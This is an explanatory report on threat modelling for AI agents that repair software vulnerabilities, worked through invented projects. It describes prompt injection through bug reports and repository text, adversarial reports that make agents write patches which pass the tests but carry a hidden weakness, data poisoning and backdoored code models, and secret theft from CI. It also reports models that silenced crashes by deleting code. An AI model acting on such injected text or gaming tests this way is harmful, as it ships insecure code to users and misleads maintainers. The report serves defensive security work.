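# Threat modelling for LLM-based vulnerability repair

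## How a language model repairs a vulnerability, and what a threat model adds

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break the software's security, such as by crashing a service, reading private data or running commands on another person's machine. A patch is a change to source code meant to fix a fault. Researchers have tried for years to automate patch writing. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text that can read and write both prose and code, now write patches for real software. In *SoK*, a preprint that grades the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that in 2024 such models mostly carried out single steps inside pipelines that people had designed, but that by October 2025 some systems patched real programs without human intervention.

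LLM-based repair systems take in text from strangers, run code, and change programs that other people rely on. A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, from whom, against which routes of attack, and with which defences. For automated repair, it must also cover failures that involve no attacker, since a model can write a bad patch in response to an honest report.

Work on vulnerability repair often uses two naming schemes. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number tracks one recognised vulnerability, as Kumari explains in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of mistake, regardless of the program it appears in. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text that a user typed becomes part of a database command. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta,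 2026) uses the CWE list to sort the flaws that language models introduce when they write code.

### One flaw from crash to release

The running example is Wherry, an invented open-source C library that unpacks archive files. Four volunteers maintain it. Each archive entry has a number for its compression method, which Wherry uses to look up a function in a table. The code never checks that the number is within the table's bounds, so a crafted archive makes the program read memory past the table's end.

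A fuzzer, a program that feeds other programs mangled inputs until one of them crashes, reveals the flaw by producing an archive with an impossible method number. That archive is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that demonstrates a vulnerability. It comes with a crash report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a C program at an illegal memory access and lists the chain of function calls that led there. *PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, describes a system that requires a PoC, a description of the vulnerability and a set of ordinary tests before it starts work. Before the model reads the crash report, the system removes memory addresses and adds explanations and repair suggestions. If a person had reported the flaw through Wherry's bug tracker, the model would read a description written in free prose by a stranger.

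Next the system builds Wherry and runs the archive through it to see whether the crash recurs. Scripts can do this, or the model can run the commands itself. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, an account of the company's internal repair operation, 19.5% of findings reproduced when agents ran them. Part of the work was distinguishing findings that did not reproduce from tests that could not run properly. OpenAI's system gives each run a fresh, isolated environment and discards it afterwards so that one run cannot contaminate the next.

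Then a person or program has to find the cause, and the line that crashes is often not the line at fault. Yu and colleagues show this with a real flaw in WASM3, an interpreter for WebAssembly programs. Wherry's flaw is modelled on it. WASM3 crashed when one function used a bad pointer. Another function had computed that pointer from an unchecked number and had already returned, so it was not in the list of calls. A human expert traced the pointer back and added a bounds check where it was computed. A plain agent with the same tools looked at a few lines around the crash, assumed that the number was at fault, and put its check before the call. The patch failed validation, and fresh attempts produced similar patches. Static analysis (checking code for faults without running it) can also suggest where to look, but it raises many false alarms.

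The right patch for Wherry is two or three lines that reject any method number outside the table. A verifier applies the patch, compiles the code, replays the PoC and runs the ordinary tests. If something fails, the model receives the result and tries again until a patch passes or the budget runs out. Yu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes stopped crashes involving already released memory by deleting the instruction that released it. This made the program leak memory, so they added a check for leaks. Using models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, their system produced patches that passed its tests for 92% of 178 real vulnerabilities. That figure counts a vulnerability as repaired if its patch passes the tests. Lbath and colleagues also require that the patch remove the root cause without breaking the software, and that a maintainer or an independent check confirm this.

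The patch now becomes a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. Most projects use CI/CD (continuous integration and deployment) to build, test and release code automatically, and it runs the tests again. A maintainer reads the proposal and either merges or rejects it. A vendor that writes patches for other people's projects may review them first. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, passes crash details and source code to CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind. The pipeline tests the patch in isolation, Google engineers review it, and the maintainers receive it attached to the vulnerability report. The engineers' review is a temporary measure for the beta phase.

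The last step is release, and a merged patch doesn't protect anyone until users run it. OpenAI found that some fixes its teams had merged had not reached its machines, and it began retesting fixes after deployment.

### A model that answers and an agent that acts

Some of the repair literature covers a much simpler setting than this pipeline. *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair* (Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which a person gives the model a piece of code and the location of the problem, and the model returns a corrected version as text. The model can only read what the person pasted in and reply, so any harm depends on a person copying the text into a program.

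A repair agent is a language model with tools that reads a report, inspects and runs code, and writes a patch. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result. How much the agent can do depends on its tools. The agent of Yu and colleagues has three, which let it view code, find a symbol's definition, and submit a patch for validation. Other agents get a command line, a browser, or an account that can open pull requests. The narrower design is safer, but it still carries some risk because validation compiles and runs code that the model has just written.

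When an agent works in a loop, text from outside can influence actions it takes before anyone reviews them. Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model follows as an instruction. It can also affect a model that only returns text, but the result is then a bad answer, whereas an agent may already have run a command. A threat model has to cover the whole repair system, which is the agent and everything around it, from report intake and the test environment to checks, review and merging.

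### Why a security fix is not an ordinary bug fix

The agent repairs a vulnerability in much the same way as it fixes an ordinary bug, such as a misaligned button, but the input may be secret. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that a fix can be released first. While the agent works on Wherry's crash, a web search, a request to a hosted model or a public branch could each reveal the flaw.

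The current value of this secrecy is disputed. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that independent rediscovery is no longer unlikely now that models search the same code. For serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, it will publish after 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed secrecy period ended. Fixes have not become faster. In Lbath and colleagues' sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, the median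 time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A 30-day deadline gives maintainers a reason to let an agent do more and to review its work less.

The output also differs, because people trust it as a security fix. Users complain when an ordinary bug fix fails, but when a security fix is wrong, the project has already announced that the hole is closed, many users have installed the update automatically, and nobody is looking for the flaw any more. In the column by Pasquale and colleagues, the security researcher Awais Rashid points to the CrowdStrike case, in which errors in one patch halted critical services around the world. A patch can also pass every test and still leave the flaw in place or add a new one.

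A published patch also helps attackers, since anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the vulnerability was. Lbath and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricts to selected partners, wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. But in the public records they examined, the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened so far.

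### How widely such systems were in use by late 2026

All the large developers now run repair programmes, and most figures for them come from the developers themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that 72 fixes from its CodeMender agent had gone into open-source projects in the agent's first six months. Google has since turned CodeMender into a managed product for companies (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). Since July 2026, C and C++ projects that use OSS-Fuzz can also receive its patches without changing any settings. In the commercial version, developers review and approve each patch before applying it (Google Cloud, *Protect codebases at machine speed*).

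*Daybreak* (2026), on OpenAI's programme of the same name, reports that the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, that people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had classed another 500,000 or more as fixed. These counts don't show how many of the patches a model wrote. Some customers do have agents write patches. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* reports that agents at the payments company Ramp found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the pull requests.

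Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and extended the offer to about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners use the model to write patches, but gives no number. Two counts from November both show that most of the flaws reported under the programme are still open. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic and 217 marked fixed, with nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes added since September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Lbath and colleagues, working from Anthropic's dashboard, count more fixes, 629 for 5,087 reports sent to outside maintainers. Repair is now the bottleneck, and the pressure to automate it will grow.

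### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but has not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable. Threat modelling is a way to set those limits before something goes wrong. Practitioners usually work through four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack made popular.

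We answer the question *What are we building?* for Wherry by drawing the pipeline described above and marking each trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. One trust boundary is the step where a stranger's report enters the model's input.

STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999, helps answer the question "What can go wrong?" Its letters stand for six types of threat.

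| Type | What happens | Example at Wherry |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or system | A stranger files a report under a known researcher's name, and it jumps the queue |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | An intruder edits the stored tests, so that a patch which leaves the flaw in place passes |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because no reliable record exists | The agent and the volunteers merge through one shared account, and nobody can show who approved a patch |
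| Information disclosure | A secret reaches people who should not have it | The agent opens a public pull request that describes the flaw before the release is ready |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | Hundreds of plausible reports use up the agent's budget and the volunteers' evenings |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights beyond their own | Text in a report steers the agent into using its write access on a stranger's behalf |

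*What will we do about it?* A project can remove the feature that creates a threat, make the attack harder, pass the risk to someone else, or accept it. Wherry could have the agent work in a private copy of the code. This would guard against the early pull request but not against a leak through a hosted model.

Answering *Did we do it well?* requires a measure, and a measure can make results look better than they are. OpenAI reports that it later rolled back 0.53% of its fixes. That is low, but a rollback happens only when somebody notices a problem, so a patch that leaves a hole open unnoticed counts as a success. The question also comes up again whenever the agent receives a new tool or permission.

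STRIDE has two weaknesses here. It has no separate row for prompt injection, because its rows list results and prompt injection is a method. The same planted text could leak a secret, waste a budget or use the agent's permissions. The second weakness matters more for repair. Every row describes someone breaking a rule, so none covers a model that misreads a genuine crash report and writes a patch that passes all the tests but leaves the vulnerability open. Wherry's volunteers would have to add a row for that themselves.

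## Setting the objectives and drawing the trust boundaries

A project can recognise a bad patch only if someone has written down what a good one does. A usable objective states a condition that a run, a log or an inspection could prove false. "The agent should produce secure patches" is not usable because no test could show that the agent had failed.

From here on the worked example is Tidegate, an invented open-source web framework. It replaces Wherry, which was enough to follow one crash from fuzzer to release, because many flaws in web software never cause a crash and Wherry had few secrets to protect. Tidegate has a public bug tracker, a private channel for undisclosed vulnerabilities, and a repair agent that opens pull requests. One maintainer merges pull requests. The CI/CD system holds a publishing token, a credential that lets its holder upload new releases to the index from which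 users install packages. The flaw under repair is in the code that unpacks uploaded archives. An archive entry whose name points outside the upload folder can overwrite files elsewhere on the server.

### Three conditions on a patch

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, write a repair as *p = V(R, i)*, where the agent *V* takes a repository *R* and a report *i* and returns a patch *p*. Their test procedure *T(R, p)* equals 1 if the patch applies cleanly and passes the required tests, and 0 otherwise. With *R + p* for the patched repository, Tidegate's patch objectives are:

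- *Closes(R, i, p)*: every known exploit path for the flaw in *i* works against *R* and fails against *R + p*.
- *Preserves(R, i, p)*: *R + p* behaves as *R* does on every legitimate input, apart from changes that the maintainer listed in advance.
- *Clean(R, p)*: *R + p* has no security weakness that *R* lacked.

A patch is good only if *Closes*, *Preserves* and *Clean* all hold. The password-manager company 1Password used a similar standard in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Of the patches it analysed, 20.1% closed the vulnerability without a security regression but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. A project that checked only whether the vulnerability was closed would have counted all of these as successes, so the conditions need separate names.

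The word "known" in the first condition matters because a patch can stop a known attack without fully fixing the flaw. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the same flaw as Tidegate's in plexus-utils, a real library in the Maven build tools for Java. In 2016 the project added a check that each entry's full path starts with the path of the extraction folder. Because the check compares characters rather than folders, an entry that lands in a neighbouring folder gets through if that folder's name starts with the extraction folder's name, as "uploads-old" starts with "uploads". The patch stopped the reported attack but left this second route open for more than nine years.

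The repair system P2Patch keeps a list of PoCs and never removes any. One agent attacks each new patch, and every attack that works joins the list that the final patch must block. In 41% of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a distinct exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. *Closes* therefore holds only as of a given date, because a new exploit can make it false even if the code hasn't changed. *Closes* also requires each exploit to work against the unpatched code first. A PoC can fail on the patched code merely because the build broke or the test timed out, so P2Patch records such a run as inconclusive rather than blocked.

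Human developers also miss exploit paths. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 1,646 vulnerabilities that had more than one patch. They classed 641 as cases of an incomplete fix and 119 as cases where a fix introduced a new bug. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2023 flaw in the data-integration project InLong. The project's developers did not patch a sibling path, forced deletion, until June 2026. Some model-written patches had already protected that path, although the models had not been instructed to check it.

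For the second condition, *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the old program as the standard. It defines a benign input as one that neither crashes the old program nor triggers a memory checker, and requires the patched program to behave identically on every such input. A single benign input on which the two programs differ proves that the patch changed something, but failing to find one proves only that the programs agree on the inputs tested.

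This definition would work for Wherry but not for Tidegate. The vulnerable framework writes the attacker's file without crashing, so the attack would count as benign behaviour that the patch must preserve. Someone has to decide which inputs are legitimate. In *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent uses the code and the type of flaw to make two lists, one of inputs to block and one of legitimate behaviour to keep. Each item becomes a test case with an expected result, and claims the agents could not confirm stay listed as unverified.

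Listed changes are exempt because developers sometimes alter safe behaviour on purpose. Sarker and Lahiri's check flagged an official patch to OpenSC, a smart-card toolkit, that deliberately made the program return an error where it had previously continued. Tidegate's maintainer should list such exceptions before the patch exists, since afterwards it is tempting to excuse any side effect as intended.

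*Clean* is the hardest condition to test, because nobody can list every weakness in *R*. Tidegate can test narrower claims: static analysis reports nothing new, the patch adds no dependency with a known serious vulnerability, and it contains no credentials. GitHub runs checks of this kind by default on code from its Copilot cloud agent. Passing them is evidence for *Clean*, but a patch with a flaw that no scanner recognises would also pass.

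### Why passing the tests is a weaker condition

"All tests pass" means *T(R, p) = 1*. Suppose Tidegate's procedure runs the reported PoC and the project's ordinary tests. A patch that meets all three conditions will then pass, unless one of the tests requires the faulty behaviour. But a patch can also pass without meeting them all, because *T* checks *Closes* against only one exploit and *Preserves* only on the inputs the tests cover, and it may not check *Clean* at all.

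Each gap has a real example. The 2016 plexus-utils fix blocked the reported archive but fails *Closes*. For *Preserves*, Sarker and Lahiri give a candidate patch to OpenSC that mistakenly reversed a condition and so rejected every valid name. It compiled, stopped the crash and passed the developers' tests, because no test checked the behaviour it had broken. For *Clean*, Trad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the patch passes *T* and also contains the behaviour the attacker wanted. They recorded many such patches, so passing the tests does not imply that a patch is safe. Honest reports can also lead to unsafe patches that pass the tests. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 33 of 319 model-written patches passed every functional test but left the code exploitable.

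### Four conditions on the system

A repair system can produce a correct patch and still leak the vulnerability report while writing it. Tidegate therefore needs objectives that cover the whole repair system and apply to every run, including runs that produce no patch.

*The system leaks no secret.* Tidegate's secrets are its credentials and any report or half-written patch for an undisclosed flaw. To test this, the maintainer can plant a fake token and a fake private report, each containing a unique string, and then search network traffic, logs, branches and comments for those strings. A match proves a leak, but a search that finds none can only rule out leaks in the channels searched.

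*Nothing runs outside the isolated environment.* This has to cover the agent's commands and the code it writes, wherever that code later runs. It is easy to forget that the CI/CD system runs the patch too. A test can start a harmless program inside the environment and confirm that it cannot read a marked file on the host or reach an outside address. However, when Shi and colleagues switched the network off during repair, their system showed no advantage on flaws that trick a server into sending requests. They think this is probably because such flaws need outgoing traffic to reproduce. A web framework will have flaws like that, so Tidegate needs a simulated network inside the environment.

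*The system stays within budget.* Shi and colleagues allowed three hours for diagnosis and two for patching. 1Password found that an average attempt with validation cost $2.11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, excluding the work of confirming that a patch is right. If Tidegate receives 100 reports in a week and allows three attempts on each, the attempts cost $843 at the higher rate. If the maintainer then spends 15 minutes on one patch per report, that takes 25 hours. The maintainer's time runs out long before the money does, so the budget needs to cap open pull requests as well as spending.

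*The system leaves a record of who caused what.* For any merged patch, the maintainer should be able to find the report, the account that filed it, the person who started the repair, the model version, the commands it ran and the person who approved the result. A maintainer can test this by picking a merged patch at random and rebuilding that chain from the records alone. GitHub's agent signs its commits, names the developer who requested the work as co-author, and links each commit to its session log.

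Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, rate repudiation as less relevant where anyone may file a bug. That is fair for strangers, whom a project can rarely hold to account, but less convincing for the agent. The paper also notes that logging a repair and labelling its changes are often optional. Without them, Tidegate couldn't tell a manipulated patch from an honest mistake.

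### Tidegate's assets and data flows

Przymus and colleagues list three assets for a repair system: the source code, the CI/CD environment, and the reviewers' time and computing resources. Tidegate has all three, and must also protect its publishing token, undisclosed reports, test suite, repair records and users' trust in its releases. The token is the highest priority because someone who steals it can publish a malicious release under Tidegate's name without changing the repository, so careful merging can't prevent the attack. The test suite is easy to overlook, but anyone who can edit it can change what *T* accepts.

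A data-flow diagram shows who sends what to whom. In Tidegate's first design, a stranger files a bug on the public tracker, and a script passes the text and files from the repository to the agent. The agent sends both to a hosted model, which returns commands and code. The agent runs these in an isolated environment, then pushes a branch and opens a pull request. CI/CD builds and tests the branch. The maintainer reads the result and merges it, and CI/CD uses the token to publish a release to the package index. In a second flow, a finder sends a report through the private channel, and only the maintainer and invited collaborators receive it before it goes to the agent.

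The next step is to mark where trust changes. Shostack + Friends, discussing a paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues, point out that writers use "trust boundary" in three senses. A dashed line on a diagram can therefore mislead if it isn't explained. Tidegate's table lists what happens at each boundary.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why trust changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reports and repository text, into the agent's input | Anyone can write a report, and the model may follow it as an instruction |
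| Private channel | Undisclosed reports and unfinished patches | Only a few people may know the flaw exists |
| Model | Reports and code go out; commands and patches come back | Another company sees the input, and nobody has checked the output |
| Isolated environment | Commands and new code | The code may do anything its surroundings allow |
| Pull request | The agent's branch, into the shared repository | Private work becomes visible to everyone |
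| CI/CD | Unmerged code, onto machines that also handle the token | Code that nobody has read runs near the most valuable asset |
| Merge and release | Reviewed code, into a published package | Users install it without reading it |

Two of these boundaries are harder to place than they look, and the first is the one around repository text. *AutoTrace* (2026), which describes a tool that works out how an attacker could trigger a known flaw, assumes that an adversary wrote everything in the repository, including the comments and variable names. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat their benchmark repositories as trusted and do not claim that their prototype could contain a malicious one. Tidegate's maintainer has reviewed the merged code but may not have looked for text aimed at a language model, and the agent may also read open pull requests and third-party packages. *AutoTrace*'s more cautious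 assumption therefore suits Tidegate better.

The other trust boundary is around the model. AutoTrace puts the language model outside the trusted part of the system and accepts a finding only if conventional program analysis supports it. A manipulated model can then make the tool miss something, but it cannot make the tool report an unsupported result. Tidegate can apply the same principle to *Closes*, where a program replays each exploit and the agent's own verdict is ignored. It cannot do this for *Clean*, since no program can certify that a patch adds no weakness. Some of the model's output will therefore reach the pull request only partially checked.

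The assumptions behind the diagram belong in writing beside it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to state their security assumptions and then consider what would happen if one were false. Tidegate assumes that its code host enforces access rules, that its model provider keeps reports confidential, and that nobody else controls the maintainer's account. If someone else does control that account, the merge boundary provides no protection.

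### Who may trigger a repair

In Tidegate's first design, any new bug report starts the agent, so the intake boundary separates the entire internet from a program that can push code. Requiring an account adds little protection because, as Przymus and colleagues point out, attackers can create or buy fake identities. GitHub sets a stricter boundary by letting only people with write access, meaning permission to change the repository, start its agent, and by withholding everyone else's comments from the agent. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that letting users without write access start Anthropic's coding agent could have allowed attackers to steal repository tokens.

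If only the maintainer can start a repair, strangers can no longer spend the budget at will, and every run has a responsible person on record. The maintainer's click is now the trust boundary for the authority to act, but the text still comes from a stranger, and the maintainer may not have seen all of it. A web page can hide comments that a program still reads, which is why GitHub filters hidden characters out of the input before its agent receives it. Tidegate must therefore still check content at the intake boundary.

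### Whether reports are public

When a vulnerability report is public, the flaw is already visible, so the main concern is what enters the system. With a private report, the main concern is leaking the flaw, so every route out of the system becomes a trust boundary, including logs and branch names. The text of a private report deserves no extra trust, because restricting who can read a report doesn't establish who wrote it.

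GitHub offers a place for this work. When a maintainer accepts a private report, the site creates a draft advisory, from which the maintainer can open a temporary private fork, a restricted copy of the repository, as Canonical's *How to apply security patches without the risk of exposing vulnerabilities* explains. To keep the flaw secret, GitHub blocks integrations, including CI, from these forks, so the automatic tests are unavailable when they are most needed. Tidegate's maintainer can run the tests by hand, or keep a separate private copy with its own test machine. The separate copy restores the automatic tests, but it is another place that holds undisclosed flaws, so the diagram has to show it.

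### Whether the model is hosted or local

A project that uses a hosted model gives the provider its code and reports, so the secrecy objective depends partly on a contract. The provider also influences whether the model will do the work. 1Password ran both of the models it used under their developers' special access programmes for security work, and a project outside such a programme may meet more refusals.

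Running the model locally moves the secrecy boundary to the edge of Tidegate's own machine. The model's output is as untrusted as before, and Tidegate now has to trust the source it downloaded the model from. Quality will probably drop too. Shi and colleagues ran their system with several models on two benchmarks. With DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, it resolved 89.13% of tasks that gave only a written description and 96.33% of tasks that included crash output. With the compact Qwen3.8-27B, it resolved 75.22% and 89.00%. Przymus and colleagues used a model of similar size, with 24 billion parameters, and note that it can run efficiently on consumer graphics cards, so a volunteer project could run one. The gap is wider on description-only reports, and most of Tidegate's private reports would be of that kind. A project could still accept that loss for undisclosed flaws and use a hosted model for everything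 already public.

### Whether a person must approve the merge

If patches merge automatically, *T* is the last check before release, and a patch that satisfies *T* but fails one of the three conditions goes straight to users. Requiring approval puts a person at the merge boundary who can ask about sibling paths or spot an odd new function. It does not protect the CI/CD boundary, because the tests run before the merge. Approval to run the code is a separate decision. By default, GitHub holds a pull request's automated workflows until someone with write access approves them, and it warns that skipping this step may let unreviewed code gain write access or reach stored secrets.

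If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, so a sole maintainer needs someone else to approve it. Scheduling the agent doesn't avoid this, because GitHub attributes scheduled work to whoever set up the schedule. Tidegate's maintainer can recruit a second reviewer, even one who looks only at security patches. Otherwise, the maintainer has to turn off the approval requirement and record in the threat model that one person both requests and approves every change.

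## Describing the attackers

The trust boundaries on Tidegate's diagram show where an attack could get in, but not who would attempt it. A useful description of an attacker states their goal, knowledge, capability and entry point (where their text or code first reaches the system). For example, an attacker might be a stranger who wants the publishing token, has read Tidegate's public workflow files, can write bug reports and reaches the agent through the tracker. The maintainer can check each part of that description against the design, which a label like "hackers" does not allow.

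### Goal, knowledge, capability and entry point

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts attackers' goals into five classes: stealing data, inserting harmful code, gaining wider access, disrupting work, and keeping a foothold for later. The goal determines which defence matters. An attacker can steal a token while the agent is running, even if the agent never produces a patch, whereas a planted vulnerability has no effect until someone merges the patch containing it.

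The attacker's goal should describe the effect on Tidegate and leave out the motive. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks. Six of them sent data to services that security researchers often use to show that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks anyway, because such a service can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief.

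Attackers can easily learn how an open-source project works. Nine of the 43 attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attackers had read those first. Tidegate's workflow files are also public. A stranger would find it harder to learn what the private reports contain or how carefully the maintainer reviews.

An attacker may also know the defences. *SkillShield* (2026), which describes security instructions for coding agents, allows for an attacker who knows the defence is in place and has read published examples of it. But its tests with disguised harmful requests used fixed wordings that were not tuned against the defence. The attacker in a threat model can therefore know more than the attacker in the experiments.

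Capability covers what the attacker can write, run or read, and how often. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* ranks attackers by capability, from those who can post content, to those who can also publish tools, to those who can also intercept network traffic. Tidegate's attackers don't fit a single ranking. Someone who only watches public patches can write nothing, and an employee of the model provider might read every private report without being able to open a pull request. Stating what the attacker cannot do also helps. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the attacker can write and rename files in a repository but cannot edit the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer wrote.

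An attacker can use some entry points only with an honest person's help. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an outside contributor who puts malicious instructions in an issue and depends on a repository owner to apply the tag that starts the agent. If only Tidegate's maintainer can start a repair, a stranger who files a report has to convince the maintainer to start one before the report can influence the model.

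### The attackers Tidegate faces

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who files reports | Weaken the upload code, steal the token or waste the maintainer's time | Public code, workflow files and earlier patches | Write report text, repeatedly | Public tracker or private channel |
| Contributor or dependency author | Run commands on the test machine or steer the agent | Public code and test set-up | Write files that the agent reads and runs | Pull requests and third-party packages |
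| Planter of training data | Make a model write unsafe code in many projects | How developers collect code, but not who will use the model | Publish code and inflate its popularity | Public repositories, long before any repair |
| Publisher of a tampered model | As above, or only when a chosen trigger appears | The model in full, little about Tidegate | Change the model before anyone downloads it | The site that hosts the model |
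| Insider at the project | Add a weakness that looks like the agent's mistake | Private reports, tests and review habits | Start repairs, edit tests, approve patches | The project's own accounts |
| Insider at the model provider | Learn of undisclosed flaws or alter patches | Everything Tidegate sends to the model | Read requests and perhaps change answers | The hosted model |
| Observer of public patches | Attack users who have not updated | Branches, pull requests and releases | Read only | None needed |

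The stranger's main tool is the adversarial bug report, a plausible report written to make the agent produce a harmful patch or waste resources. No one has measured how common these reports are. Of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 39 were in issues, but they searched only for text that GitHub hides from human readers. Their rate of one attack per 3.3 million items therefore does not measure false reports written in visible text.

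Contributors and dependency authors have an advantage over the stranger because the agent not only reads their files but also runs them. One of the four attack routes in *AgentBouncer* (2026) is code that runs during normal work, such as testing. A dependency author does not need to know about Tidegate, because a malicious package affects every project that installs it.

The planter of training data uses data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model produces. This attacker may also train in a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone must then get the trigger into the model's input, possibly through a bug report. The same person could plant the data and submit the report, and so fit two rows of the table. The publisher of a tampered model matters most if Tidegate runs a downloaded model for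 its private reports.

A project insider who could commit bad code directly may still use the agent for cover, because the record then shows an apparently honest mistake by a machine. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) describes an engineer or manager who can write work tickets and spreads one harmful change across several that look routine. The coding agent receives one ticket at a time, and no single ticket contains a harmful request, so checking each ticket alone finds nothing wrong. Tidegate has a single maintainer, so its most likely insiders are a collaborator invited to work on a private report and someone who has taken over the maintainer's account.

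The observer breaks no rule and leaves no trace. An observer can work out an exploit from a published fix, and can also see how the agent responded to a report and use that to write a better one.

### What the attacker's patch must achieve

For an attacker who wants a vulnerability in Tidegate's code, Trad and colleagues set two conditions that a single patch must meet. In the notation of Tidegate's patch objectives, the attacker submits a report *i′*, the agent returns the patch *p′ = V(R, i′)*, and the attack succeeds if

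*Payload(R, p′) = 1* and *T(R, p′) = 1*.

*Payload* equals 1 if the patched code contains the weakness the attacker wanted and the program can reach it. *T* is the same test procedure as before. Because an agent may answer the same report with different patches, the attacker looks for the report that maximises

*Pr[Payload = 1 and T = 1]*.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, treat the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a report whose patch gives the right output on every test input but makes the program misbehave on an input the attacker chooses. The result is a correct but vulnerable patch, which fixes the reported fault and passes the tests but contains a security weakness.

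These conditions are hard to meet together. A payload has to change what the program does, and tests are meant to detect such changes, so a weakness that affects more inputs is more likely to fail a test. In 14 reports, Przymus and colleagues asked an agent to undo an earlier security fix, and seven of the resulting patches failed the project's tests. An attacker could pass the tests by putting the weakness in code that nothing calls, but then no input would reach it and *Payload* would be 0. The weakness has to be somewhere that the attacker's input reaches and no test input does. At Tidegate, that might be a path check that is skipped only for archives with an unusual header.

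The wording of the report creates another conflict, since text about the payload can obscure the bug that the agent must fix. Chen and colleagues measured how often one agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced a correct patch at the first attempt. It did so on 48% of tasks without an attack, 34% with an adapted version of Przymus and colleagues' method, and 21% with an attack tool designed for code generation. The rate stayed at 48% with Chen and colleagues' own method, SWExploit, which leaves most of a genuine bug report intact and confines the weakness to a branch that runs only on a chosen input.

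Results from SWEADV, the set of adversarial reports that Trad and colleagues built, suggest that a careful attacker can almost remove the conflict between inserting a payload and passing the tests. With GPT-5-Mini, 81.7% of patches contained the payload, 63.5% passed the tests, and 52.5% did both. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 51.9% would do both. The same calculation for the other two models comes within one percentage point of the measured rate.

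A likely reason is that these payloads take their input from environment variables, settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on, and so probably stay inactive during the tests, which helps the patch pass. This also makes the patch harder to exploit, because someone must later set those variables on the victim's server, which a stranger on the internet normally can't do.

Attackers with other goals can ignore *T*. In 19 of the 43 attacks on GitHub, attackers tried to steal secrets from the agent's environment, and in eight they tried to falsify an agent's verdict. Neither goal requires a patch that passes.

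### How the published threat models differ

Studies of poisoning assume an attacker who never contacts the project. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls a small fraction of a model's training data, for example through public repositories. The table lists this threat model alongside three in which the attacker writes reports.

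| Study | Attacker controls | Attacker knows | After the model has answered | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | Text in a public report form, never the model | Preferably the source code | Tests, scanners and perhaps a person check the patch | The result serves the attacker's goal, whether or not the tests pass |
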